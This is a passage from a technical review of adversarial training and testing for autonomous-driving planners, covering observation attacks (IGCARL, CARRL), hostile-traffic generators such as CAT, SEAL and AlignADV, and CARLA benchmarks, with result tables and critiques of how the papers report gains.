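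The left-hand formula is the collision-risk constraint. The attacker's critic estimates how likely a collision is after a given acceleration, so the program can use it to check the action the car would take with accurate observations. Constant attacks during training might teach the car to misread normal traffic, and this constraint is meant to prevent that. The limit of 0.01 is not exactly a 1 per cent collision risk, because the critic's estimate includes a bonus for random behaviour. The constraint also uses the lower estimate from the attacker's two critics, which tends to understate the risk.

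The right-hand formula is the policy-consistency constraint, which limits how far a false observation may change the car's action. Suppose an action of 1 means full acceleration, 7.6 m/s². A difference of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s², at every step would exactly meet the limit. So would a difference of 1, which could turn coasting into full acceleration, at one step in a hundred and no difference at the others.

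Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, with a learning rate of 0.00005. If the average squared difference were 0.11, each update would add 0.000005 to the multiplier. Training lasts at most 90,000 steps, so even if the multiplier were updated at every step and the difference never shrank, it would end at 0.45. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with a sketch of a turn but don't report success rates with either constraint removed, so readers can't tell how much each one contributes.

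### CARRL: a few well-timed attacks

Wei and colleagues published CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning) in January 2026. Its attacker can act at no more than 5 of the 30 steps, so that training concentrates on the dangerous moments of the turn. The attacker's network receives the true observation, the action the car would otherwise take, and the number of attacks left. It has one output for whether to attack and another for the target acceleration. The program trains the acceleration output only on steps with an attack, because it has no effect on other steps.

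Such an attacker gives the car little experience of attacks, since at most a sixth of the steps in a full episode involve a false observation. The car learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. With a single buffer, a batch of 64 would contain about 11 attacked steps at most. CARRL instead stores attacked and normal steps in separate buffers and draws 32 from each, so the car trains on a much higher proportion of attacks than it meets while still learning from normal driving.

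CARRL also has a consistency constraint, but applies it only to attacked steps. The average KL divergence between the car's action probabilities given the true observation and given the false one must stay below 0.1. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this allows the mean to shift by about 0.45 standard deviations. Normal steps have zero divergence, so if the average covered all steps and a sixth of them were under attack, the attacked steps could have a divergence of 0.6, a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, and still meet the limit.

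Training alternates between the attacker and the car, so the attacks change as the car improves. As with IGCARL, the paper reports no results for training without the separate buffers or without the constraint.

### Success rates

The table shows the percentage of successful turns in the two papers. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian adds a safety constraint, and FNI (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning) is another method for safe driving. None of these five trains under attack.

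| Method | No attack, IGCARL paper | IGCARL's attacker, ε = 0.03 | IGCARL's attacker, ε = 0.05 | No attack, CARRL paper | CARRL's attacker, ε = 0.03 | CARRL's attacker, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| SAC | 100 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 43.0 | 12.8 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 87.3 | 42.3 | 17.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 |
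| FNI | 100 | 50.3 | 7.0 | 100 | 43.7 | 23.3 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 74.5 | 87.2 | – | – | – |
| CARRL | – | – | – | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

With a budget of 0.05, IGCARL's attacker defeated all five methods that don't train under attack. SAC-Lagrangian's safety constraint gave no protection, much as in the robot tests by Liu and colleagues. Against CARRL's attacker, SAC-Lagrangian did better than DARRL, even though DARRL trains under attack.

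The two new methods still crash often by the standards of road traffic. Under attack at 0.05, IGCARL crashed in about one turn in 8 and CARRL in about one in 23. The perfect scores without an attack come from only 200 turns each, so the true crash rate could still be up to about 1.5 per cent.

Fan and colleagues also tested an attack budget of 0.01. IGCARL completed 96.0 per cent of its turns, DARRL 97.4 per cent, and SAC, which has no defence, 99.2 per cent. These differences are smaller than the 4-point spread in IGCARL's result, so there is no sign that the training helped against such small changes.

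Fan and colleagues traced a single turn step by step at an attack budget of 0.05. IGCARL's actions hardly changed during the first 14 steps, and it did not crash. Every other method crashed while crossing the junction, between about steps 15 and 20, after the effects of several attacked steps had added up.

Both methods also kept their lead when traffic was lighter or heavier than the default. With an arrival probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, CARRL beat the best other method by 26.5 to 41.5 points, depending on the budget.

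### Relative gains and percentage points

The two papers use percentages differently. IGCARL's abstract claims a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. This gain is relative, since IGCARL's 87.17 per cent is 19 percentage points above DARRL's 68.17 per cent. "At least" is true only of the two larger budgets, because IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL at 0.01.

CARRL's reported gain of 47.43 per cent is the difference in percentage points between its 95.60 and SAC-Lagrangian's 48.17. Its abstract also gives a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66 per cent, which is again in percentage points. That figure comes from a larger budget of 0.07, where CARRL crashed in 38.67 per cent of turns and SAC-Lagrangian in 61.33 per cent.

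Here are both main results at 0.05 in the same units:

| Comparison | Gain in success rate | Relative increase in successes | Relative reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL against DARRL | 19.0 points | 27.9% | 60% |
| CARRL against SAC-Lagrangian | 47.4 points | 98.5% | 91% |

### Inconsistencies in the results

IGCARL completed 74.5 per cent of its turns at a budget of 0.03 and 87.2 per cent at 0.05. DARRL also did better at the larger budget. This is suspicious, since a perfect attacker would never do less harm with a larger budget. Fan and colleagues don't specify whether they tested the same policy at both budgets. If they did, the attacker at 0.05 missed some of the best attacks, and the policy's true worst-case success rate at that budget is no higher than about 74.5 per cent. If they trained a separate policy for each budget, the one trained at 0.05 may be more robust.

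DARRL's results are also hard to reconcile. Without an attack, it completed 98.5 per cent of its turns in one paper and 81.7 per cent in the other, although the task, traffic density and acceleration range were the same. Neither paper compares its version of DARRL with He and colleagues' results. DARRL's crashes without an attack account for part of CARRL's 53-point lead over it at 0.05.

The discrepancy is harder to explain under attack. CARRL's attacker can act at only five steps, while IGCARL's can act at every step, so CARRL's should do less harm. It did with SAC-Lagrangian, whose success rate at 0.05 was 48.2 per cent under CARRL's attacker and 4.8 per cent under IGCARL's. But DARRL's success rate was lower under CARRL's attacker, at 42.2 per cent, than under IGCARL's, at 68.2 per cent. Either the two DARRL policies or the two attackers must have differed in quality. DARRL's results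 also varied widely within each paper. At 0.03, their spread in the IGCARL paper was 23 points, more than the 17-point gap between DARRL and IGCARL.

For the same reasons, CARRL's 95.6 per cent and IGCARL's 87.2 per cent don't show that CARRL is the better defence. The two papers share four authors, and the CARRL paper cites IGCARL but doesn't test it.

The tests also favour the new methods. IGCARL and CARRL each faced the kind of attacker they had trained against, while DARRL had trained against a different kind. Neither paper states whether a new attacker was trained against each finished policy. CARRL's lead in success rate disappeared when its attacker could act at every step, and part of its safety may come from driving more slowly than the other methods.

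The number of trials reported in the CARRL paper also doesn't match many of its results. Wei and colleagues state that they ran 500 test episodes for each of five training runs. An average over those 2,500 episodes would be a multiple of 0.04 per cent, but many of the published success rates, such as 61.33 and 48.17 per cent, are not. All the published rates except CARRL's 95.60 per cent fit three runs of 200 episodes, so the paper's main result may rest on a different number of trials from the others.

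### Comparisons by others

No outside group appears to have compared DARRL, IGCARL and CARRL. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, tested a version of DARRL in the driving simulator CARLA, where a gradient-based attack made it crash almost twice as often as PPO and SAC. However, they work in the same laboratory as DARRL's developers, and they trained that version only on accurate observations, which leaves out the core of the method.

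In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) argue that most researchers in this field build their own attacks and tests, which makes claims of robustness hard to reproduce or compare. They wrote a shared software library and used it to test 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, with attack budgets of up to 0.05. Half used a simulated moon lander, and the other half used a car on a highway in highway-env.

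The attacks hardly affected the car. Even the worst result without a defence, averaged over the budgets, was 96.9 per cent of the normal reward. A budget that ruins most policies in the left turn can therefore be almost harmless in another task. The attacks also had a different aim, which was to disturb the policy's choice of action rather than to cause a crash, and the score measured reward rather than collisions. One policy earned exactly its normal reward under every attack and with every defence, which suggests that it behaved much the same whatever it observed.

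Some defences did more harm than the attacks. An undefended SAC policy on the highway kept its full reward under attack, but it kept only 15 to 17 per cent when a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. Averaging the last three observations worked better on the moon lander, where it raised the reward from 59 to 75 per cent of normal under the most harmful attack on SAC.

All these defences filter observations at run time and leave the policy unchanged. Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training to the library, which would let other researchers test methods such as IGCARL and CARRL under the same attacks.

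## Can a planner be trained against dangerous behaviour by other drivers?

Planners trained against dangerous drivers crash less often in simulation, but still far too often for a real road. In one set of tests on recorded traffic, such training cut the crash rate from 43 to 28 per cent in scenes where another car drove into the planner's path. The planner observes these scenes correctly and the danger is real, unlike in an observation attack.

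Researchers usually describe the training as a game between two players:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi,f).$$

J is the average total reward of policy π, and f describes how the surrounding traffic moves. The attacker picks the f that lowers J most, and the planner learns the policy that does best against it. The set 𝓕 contains the movements that count as realistic, and it limits the attacker as the perturbation budget epsilon does in an observation attack. Without this limit, the attacker could surround the car and ram it. But realism has no simple measure like epsilon, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

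The usual training loop takes a recorded traffic scene and changes one vehicle's path so that it threatens the planner's car. The planner drives through the altered scene, the program updates the planner's network, and the loop repeats with another scene.

### CAT

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, builds this loop on 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. In each 9-second scene, the attacker is the one other road user that Waymo labelled as relevant to the recording car. CAT keeps the first second as recorded and replaces the attacker's path for the other eight.

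To choose the new path, a trajectory predictor called DenseTNT proposes 32 candidates and gives each a probability. The program also keeps the planner's five latest drives through the same scene. It checks each candidate against each of these drives and computes

$$\text{score}_i = P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\, C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij}=\begin{cases}0.99^{k} & \text{if the cars collide at step } k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

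P_i is the probability of candidate i and measures how plausible it is. Q_j is the likelihood of drive j under the planner's policy. The factor 0.99 favours early collisions because forecasts get less reliable with time. The attacker follows the candidate with the highest score.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which all five drives are equally likely:

| Candidate path | Plausibility | Drives it hits | Collision step | Score |
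|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.60 | 0 of 5 | – | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.10 | 4 of 5 | 30 | 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.059 |
| Swerves across the road | 0.02 | 5 of 5 | 20 | 0.02 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.016 |

CAT picks the cut-in, which is less likely to cause a crash than the swerve but five times as plausible. However, any path that hits the car scores higher than every path that doesn't. If the swerve were the only candidate that hit the car, CAT would pick it despite its plausibility of 0.02.

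This calculation takes about 3 seconds per scene, compared with about 150 for STRIVE, an earlier generator that searches for a dangerous path by gradient steps. The speed matters because training uses thousands of scenes and needs new attacks as the planner improves. Against a fixed, trained policy, CAT caused a crash in 69 per cent of scenes and STRIVE in 66 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained planners on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first with the recorded traffic and then with new CAT attacks computed against each finished planner. They compared CAT with training on unaltered recordings, on rule-based attacks, and on attacks computed once, before training, against the recorded car's path. Route completion is the share of the route that the car covers.

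| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completion | Crashes, CAT attacks | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks computed once | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes by about a third in both tests without lowering route completion on recorded traffic. Updating the attacks during training worked better than computing them once. Training on rule-based attacks prevented nearly as many crashes, but the resulting planners covered 10 percentage points less of the route on recorded traffic, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving.

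A crash rate of 13 per cent in ordinary recorded traffic would be unacceptable on a real road. Some of the crashes may be caused by the simulation, since a replayed car doesn't brake when the planner's car slows down in front of it.

### SEAL and attackers that react

A CAT attacker follows its chosen path whatever the planner does. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) object that the attacker often drives straight at the other car without trying to avoid a crash, which few human drivers would do. They also argue that CAT leaves out dangerous situations that end without a collision, such as those that force the planner to brake hard.

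SEAL starts from the same 32 candidates but ranks them with a neural network that predicts two quantities:

$$f_{\text{coll}}=e^{-d_{\min}/8}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}}=1-e^{-D/8}.$$

Here d_min is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres, and D is how far the attack displaces the planner's car from its previous path, summed over all time steps. A near miss at 2 metres gives an f_coll of 0.78. Because D is a sum, f_diff rises quickly. An average displacement of 10 centimetres over 80 steps gives 0.63, and an average of half a metre gives 0.99. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes a moderate swerve from a violent one.

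The attacker follows the best candidate until shortly before the most dangerous moment. A second policy then takes over and reacts to the planner's actions, choosing among one-second manoeuvres learned from simulated driving that ended in a collision or near miss.

Stoler and colleagues tested each planner on attacks from several generators, including GOOSE, which uses reinforcement learning to reshape the attacker's path. They also used two sets of unaltered Waymo recordings, one ordinary and one selected for risky interactions. Each cell shows the percentages of runs that succeeded, that crashed and that left the road. The figures are medians of four training runs, so they don't always add up to 100.

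| Training | GOOSE attacks | CAT attacks | SEAL attacks | Ordinary recordings | Risky recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 41 / 37 / 23 | 32 / 46 / 22 | 33 / 50 / 21 | 48 / 21 / 28 | 28 / 38 / 33 |
| GOOSE | 37 / 35 / 30 | 25 / 47 / 31 | 26 / 46 / 27 | 44 / 23 / 34 | 19 / 42 / 36 |
| CAT | 35 / 27 / 39 | 32 / 32 / 40 | 31 / 34 / 36 | 50 / 15 / 36 | 24 / 38 / 37 |
| SEAL | 44 / 27 / 27 | 42 / 32 / 24 | 38 / 36 / 25 | 59 / 15 / 27 | 38 / 29 / 33 |

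Under CAT's own attacks, training with CAT cut crashes from 46 to 32 per cent but raised road departures from 22 to 40 per cent, so the success rate didn't change. Because a planner that swerves off the road to avoid a car has still failed, the crash rate alone overstates the benefit of the training.

SEAL had the highest success rate in all five tests. Its reported gain of 21.5 per cent over the best alternative is relative, and the absolute gain is 3 to 10 percentage points. In the three tests with attacks, SEAL and CAT crashed at almost the same rate, but SEAL succeeded more often because it left the road less. On the risky recordings, SEAL also crashed less, while CAT crashed as often as the planner trained without attacks. This comparison is the most relevant to real driving because no program had altered those scenes.

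SEAL's attacks were also milder. Across all the planners tested, 3.6 per cent of runs with SEAL ended in a severe head-on collision, compared with 5.9 per cent for CAT and 11.7 per cent for GOOSE. The planners trained against GOOSE, which had the most violent attacks, performed worst.

### Scenes with no escape

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the results of different actions. Suppose a car in the next lane swerves into the planner's car from half a metre away. If braking, steering and accelerating all end in the same crash, the planner can't learn which action was best. It may still learn that driving near other cars leads to heavy penalties, and after many such scenes it may become overcautious or stop altogether.

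One remedy is to discourage attackers from creating hopeless situations. In *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a planner against up to five attackers on a simulated motorway and give the attackers a bonus when the planner's expected reward is high. The planner's updates take into account how the attackers will respond, as a leader's decisions do in a Stackelberg game.

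Against the attackers from this training, the original planner collided in 33 per cent of runs and the retrained one in 13 per cent. But 69 per cent of the retrained planner's runs ended early because the attackers hit one another. The evidence that the restraint itself helps is also weak, since the planner's collision rate was 13.3 per cent without it and 12.3 per cent with a moderate bonus.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, instead require that every scene has a way out. Their method, AlignADV, looks for the altered scene φ′ that solves

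$$\min_{\phi'} J(\pi_\theta,\phi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,\phi')\ge\delta_{\text{safe}} .$$

The scene should be as hard as possible for the current planner, π_θ, but at least one policy in the set of all policies, Π, must reach the safety threshold δ_safe.

No program can try every policy, so AlignADV tests each scene with a single rule-based driver. A scene counts as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and covers at least 85 per cent of the route. Unlike a real planner, the driver knows exactly where every other car will go, so it can brake before an attacker begins to turn. Some scenes that pass the test may therefore be impossible for a real planner. The driver also responds to threats only by braking or accelerating, so a scene that a planner could escape by steering may fail the test.

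Mei and colleagues use these verdicts to retrain the generator by direct preference optimisation, a method first developed for language models. Each training example pairs a solvable path w with an unsolvable path l for the same scene, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G(w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\log\frac{G(l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right).$$

G is the probability that the new generator produces a given path, G_ref is the original generator's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the solvable path becomes more likely and the unsolvable one less likely. With β = 0.05, doubling the solvable path's probability and halving the unsolvable one's lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. If all 32 candidates are unsolvable, the program ranks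 paths higher when they let the rule-based driver get further before the crash.

Retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable ones rose from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The paths remained about as varied and as dangerous as before. Only 4 per cent of the original paths were unsolvable, but they probably made up a larger share of the scenes CAT used for training, because CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash.

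### AlignADV's curriculum and results

AlignADV also changes how often the planner trains on each scene. A separate network predicts the planner's chance of success in a scene from its actions in 149 standard situations and in moments from earlier drives through that scene. Each scene's sampling weight is 1 minus its predicted success rate, so a scene with a rate of 30 per cent comes up seven times as often as one with 90 per cent. The program updates the predictions every 25,000 steps.

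A scene that no planner could handle safely would receive the highest weight, so this curriculum depends on the generator to keep such scenes out. The predictor is correct about 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88.5 per cent in the tenth of cases where it predicts failure with the highest confidence.

Mei and colleagues trained planners on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. The last four rows of the table all use the solvable generator but differ in how training scenes are chosen. "Fixed difficulty" uses a preset score for each scene, and "past results" uses the planner's earlier performance on that scene.

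| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completion, normal | Crashes, attacked | Route completion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable, random choice | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable, fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable, past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
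| AlignADV | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Compared with CAT, the full method cut crashes by 26 per cent in normal traffic and 12 per cent under attack. Route completion also rose, so the planner did not avoid crashes by stopping. The solvable generator alone brought small gains of 1.2 points in normal traffic and 2.5 under attack. One point is about one of the 98 test scenes, and AlignADV's crash rate under attack varied by 3.5 points between training runs.

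The reported saving of up to 40.6 per cent of training steps is for normal traffic, where CAT needed 950,002 steps to bring its crash rate below 16 per cent and AlignADV needed 564,274. Under attack, with a threshold of 36 per cent, the saving was 30.9 per cent. Both thresholds are just above CAT's final crash rates of 15.95 and 35.77 per cent, so CAT reached them only near the end of training. A looser threshold could have given a much smaller saving. The step counts also exclude the simulations that AlignADV needs beforehand to train its success predictor.

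Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, train a planner on dangerous scenes that are guaranteed to have an escape. Their program rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, puts a vehicle on a collision course, and computes a path by which the planner's car can steer around it or stop in time. It rejects head-on threats from a moving car if it finds no way to steer clear. The planner then learns to imitate the escape path from realistic camera images, so the method needs no reward.

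Theocharous and colleagues used 100 such scenes to retrain two end-to-end planners and tested both in 2,000 closed-loop runs on a separate benchmark, NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. UniAD had seemed to learn well in an open-loop test, where its rate of planned collisions three seconds ahead fell from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent. They suggest that SparseDrive gained more because they had added evasive manoeuvres to the fixed set of paths from which it builds its plans. Adding those paths without retraining raised its collision rate to 57 per cent. They also kept the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed loop, so its result may be somewhat better than it would be on a fresh test.

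Training on a larger share of dangerous scenes doesn't always produce a better planner. *RiskStage* (2026) retrained three end-to-end planners with different shares of attacked scenes. All three had the fewest open-loop collisions on attacked scenes when every training scene was attacked, but they drove best in closed loop when 25 or 50 per cent were.

### Diffusion-based generators

A newer group of generators uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic traffic by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, the program can push the result towards danger. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, choose the push u that solves

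$$\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_u}[\Phi]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\Vert\,p_0).$$

Φ is low when the planner fails, p₀ is the model's normal distribution of traffic, and p_u is the distribution after the push. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, so λ sets how heavily unrealistic behaviour is penalised. This method can create new paths, whereas CAT can only choose among 32 finished ones. It can also move several cars together, for example by making a distant car disturb a nearer one, which then threatens the planner.

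To keep the search manageable, the program alters the behaviour of only a few cars that repeatedly come close to collisions, after a small language model has ruled out unsuitable ones such as parked cars. The planner then trains on the failures, and the next round attacks the updated planner. In tests on two collections of recorded driving, the method improved collision discovery over the best earlier generators by 9 per cent on nuScenes and up to 21 per cent on nuPlan. Guo and colleagues report that retraining made the planner substantially more robust.

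Pushing simulated drivers strongly toward dangerous behaviour makes traffic less realistic, and *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) lets the tester adjust the balance between realism and danger. An attacker that aims for the planner's current position often causes an abrupt, unavoidable crash. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the attacker aim for where the planner's car will be a little later, which leaves the planner more time to react.

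Pal and colleagues used their generator to test planners, not to train them. In 25 motorway scenes, a car cut in and braked. The planner that scored higher in normal traffic fell from 84.7 to 54.0 on nuPlan's 100-point scale, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3. Neither tried to steer around the car. The results show that a planner with a good benchmark score can still do badly when another driver behaves dangerously, but they are a poor measure of how often such planners fail, because the researchers picked the scenes by hand.

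### Misleading the trajectory predictor

Another driver can also create danger without getting in the way. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the lane marking and back. The planner's forecasting module, or trajectory predictor, may wrongly predict that the car is about to merge. The planner then brakes hard unnecessarily, and a car behind may hit its vehicle.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied such attacks in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and Cao, Xiao and colleagues worked on making them realistic in *AdvDO* (2022). *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a black-box version that uses only the predictor's outputs.

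More varied training data gives some protection. *STEP* (2025) attacked four predictors. Three of them lost less accuracy when trained on a large, diverse dataset than when trained on a smaller set of roundabout recordings. The fourth was more robust by design, although larger changes still reduced its accuracy.

Another defence is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observed paths many times and combines the resulting forecasts, so that a small deliberate change has less influence. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, found that it made several predictors more robust without reducing their normal accuracy. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, warn that defences without a mathematical guarantee often fail against more sophisticated attacks, and use smoothing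 to provide one for pedestrian forecasts. These results concern the accuracy of forecasts, and a better forecast prevents a crash only if the planner uses it well.

### Collision penalties and cost limits

None of the methods above that train a planner by reinforcement learning against hostile cars sets an explicit limit on the planner's crashes. CAT's reward is the distance covered minus a fixed penalty for a collision. AlignADV and the Stackelberg method also subtract a penalty, and AlignADV reports an average cost, but only as a test result. SEAL describes no cost limit. The designer therefore has to guess how large to make the penalty.

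Related work does include explicit limits. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) applies a Lagrange multiplier to the attacking vehicles to curb unreasonable interference. In IGCARL, Fan and colleagues constrain the planner itself, but train it against falsified observations.

The two approaches could be combined, since CAT works with any learning algorithm, including a constrained one. It would then matter even more that the training scenes are solvable. If 4 per cent of them offered no way to avoid a crash, no policy could meet a limit of one crash per hundred runs. The multiplier would keep rising, and training would increasingly favour a planner that stops driving even in scenes it could have handled.

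## What do tests in the CARLA simulator show?

Learned planners that handle ordinary traffic in the CARLA simulator often fail when other drivers behave dangerously or when someone tampers with the camera images. Retraining on such attacks can help, and in the clearest case it cut a planner's collision rate at busy junctions from 17.5 to 8.1 per cent. But few CARLA studies have measured this effect, and studies that combine an attacker with a cost limit are hard to find.

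### How CARLA scores a drive

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, first published in 2017. It moves vehicles and pedestrians through model towns and renders what the car's cameras and laser scanner would record. Researchers can therefore use it to test end-to-end planners, unlike SUMO and highway-env, which don't produce realistic sensor data. The simulator typically advances by a twentieth of a second, waits for the planner's steering, throttle and brake commands, then renders the next images.

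CARLA is not itself a benchmark. Research groups add their own routes, traffic and scoring rules, so a score of 80 on one CARLA benchmark may mean something different on another. Most of them use some version of the driving score, which for one route is

$$DS = RC \times \prod_j p_j .$$

RC is route completion, the percentage of the route the car covers. Each infraction j multiplies the score by a penalty factor p_j. In the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, a public competition, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The benchmark averages the scores of all routes.

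A planner can crash often and still get a high driving score. One that finished every route but hit a vehicle on one route in ten would score 96. Different failures can also produce the same score, since 60 could mean a completed route with one such collision or a faultless drive that stopped after 60 per cent of the distance.

Bench2Drive, now the most widely used CARLA benchmark for end-to-end planners, has 220 short routes with one difficult situation each. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes the car completes in time without an infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the newer CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 rules multiply the driving score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while Bench2Drive measures speed separately and allows more time. The same planner therefore scores higher under Bench2Drive's rules.

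### SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tested planners in eight situations that, according to the US road safety agency, often precede crashes. In one, a cyclist or pedestrian appears from behind an obstacle, and in another, a crossing car runs a red light. Each situation has ten routes.

Four generators turned these situations into specific scenarios. Learning-to-collide uses reinforcement learning to choose the starting positions of other road users. AdvSim adjusts their paths by Bayesian optimisation, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization does so under constraints from traffic rules and physics. CARLA's own scenario generator tries combinations of settings within hand-written rules.

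The agents trained in ordinary traffic using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG). In the basic version, each agent received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate and a signal for a vehicle in front. Xu and colleagues then compared the agents in dangerous scenarios and in ordinary versions of the same situations, in which CARLA's autopilot drove the other vehicles. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines ten measures. The collision rate makes up about half of it.

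| Agent | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous scenarios | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 40% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 38% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 24% |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 17% |

The three agents that did well in ordinary traffic scored almost the same there, but their collision rates in the dangerous scenarios ranged from 60 per cent for PPO to 83 per cent for SAC. An agent's score in ordinary traffic was therefore a poor guide to its safety in dangerous scenarios. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance in ordinary traffic and safety in dangerous scenarios, but the evidence for one is weak, because PPO scored only 0.014 below SAC in ordinary traffic and the paper gives no error bars.

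The collision rates also overstate how often these agents would crash in new dangerous scenarios, because the researchers tested the four basic agents on scenarios that had already made at least two of them crash. They kept 2,352 such scenarios out of the 3,140 generated. The basic agents also lacked information about vehicles approaching from the side, although agents with camera images or an overhead picture did much worse in the dangerous scenarios too.

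Scenarios from CARLA's rule-based generator had the highest selection rate, 85.5 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent for Learning-to-collide. Hand-written rules can therefore produce scenarios that are difficult for several planners at least as reliably as a trained attacker can.

SafeBench measured weaknesses but did not retrain the agents on the dangerous scenarios or set an explicit safety constraint. According to the paper, an agent earned reward in proportion to its forward speed, and lost 1 for a collision and 10 for exceeding a speed threshold. A crash thus carried a smaller penalty than a moment of speeding, not counting the reward the agent could no longer earn after the crash.

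### KING

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) retrained a planner on the collisions they found. Their attacker controls up to four other vehicles for 20 seconds and chooses each vehicle's steering and acceleration at 80 time steps, which makes 640 numbers for four vehicles. Gradients would speed up the search, but CARLA can't compute how changing one of these numbers would alter the rest of the drive.

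KING therefore calculates the vehicles' movements with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. Simple formulas, each with a derivative, give the next position, heading and speed from the current ones and the chosen action. If a vehicle accelerates by an extra 0.1 m/s² during step 10, and each step lasts a quarter of a second, it gains 0.025 m/s and will be nearly 20 centimetres further along at step 40. The program can use the derivatives to trace this effect backwards and find which earlier actions would have brought the vehicle closer to the planner's car.

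It adjusts the actions to minimise

$$\mathcal{C} = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}} .$$

The first term is the average distance between the planner's car and the attacking vehicle closest to it. The second rises when two attacking vehicles get too close to each other, and the third rises when one approaches the edge of the road. The coefficients λ and γ weight the second and third terms. The planner drives through each new version of the scene and can react, but the gradient doesn't account for its reactions. The method therefore has to run the planner many times but doesn't need access to the planner's weights.

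With three minutes of computing per route, KING found a collision in 82.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best method that didn't use gradients. Including the planner's reactions in the gradient lowered the figure to 75.8 per cent, because each attempt took longer.

In about a fifth of the scenes, a rule-based expert driver found no escape, even though it knew the state of all the traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues discarded those scenes, recorded the expert's escapes in the others, and retrained a planner to imitate them. The planner's input is an overhead picture with the true positions of all vehicles, so the experiment excludes perception errors. The table compares planners trained on different data, tested on KING scenes left out of training and on 82 routes through busy junctions with hand-written scenarios.

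| Data for retraining | Collisions, held-out KING scenes | Collisions, busy junctions | Driving score, busy junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

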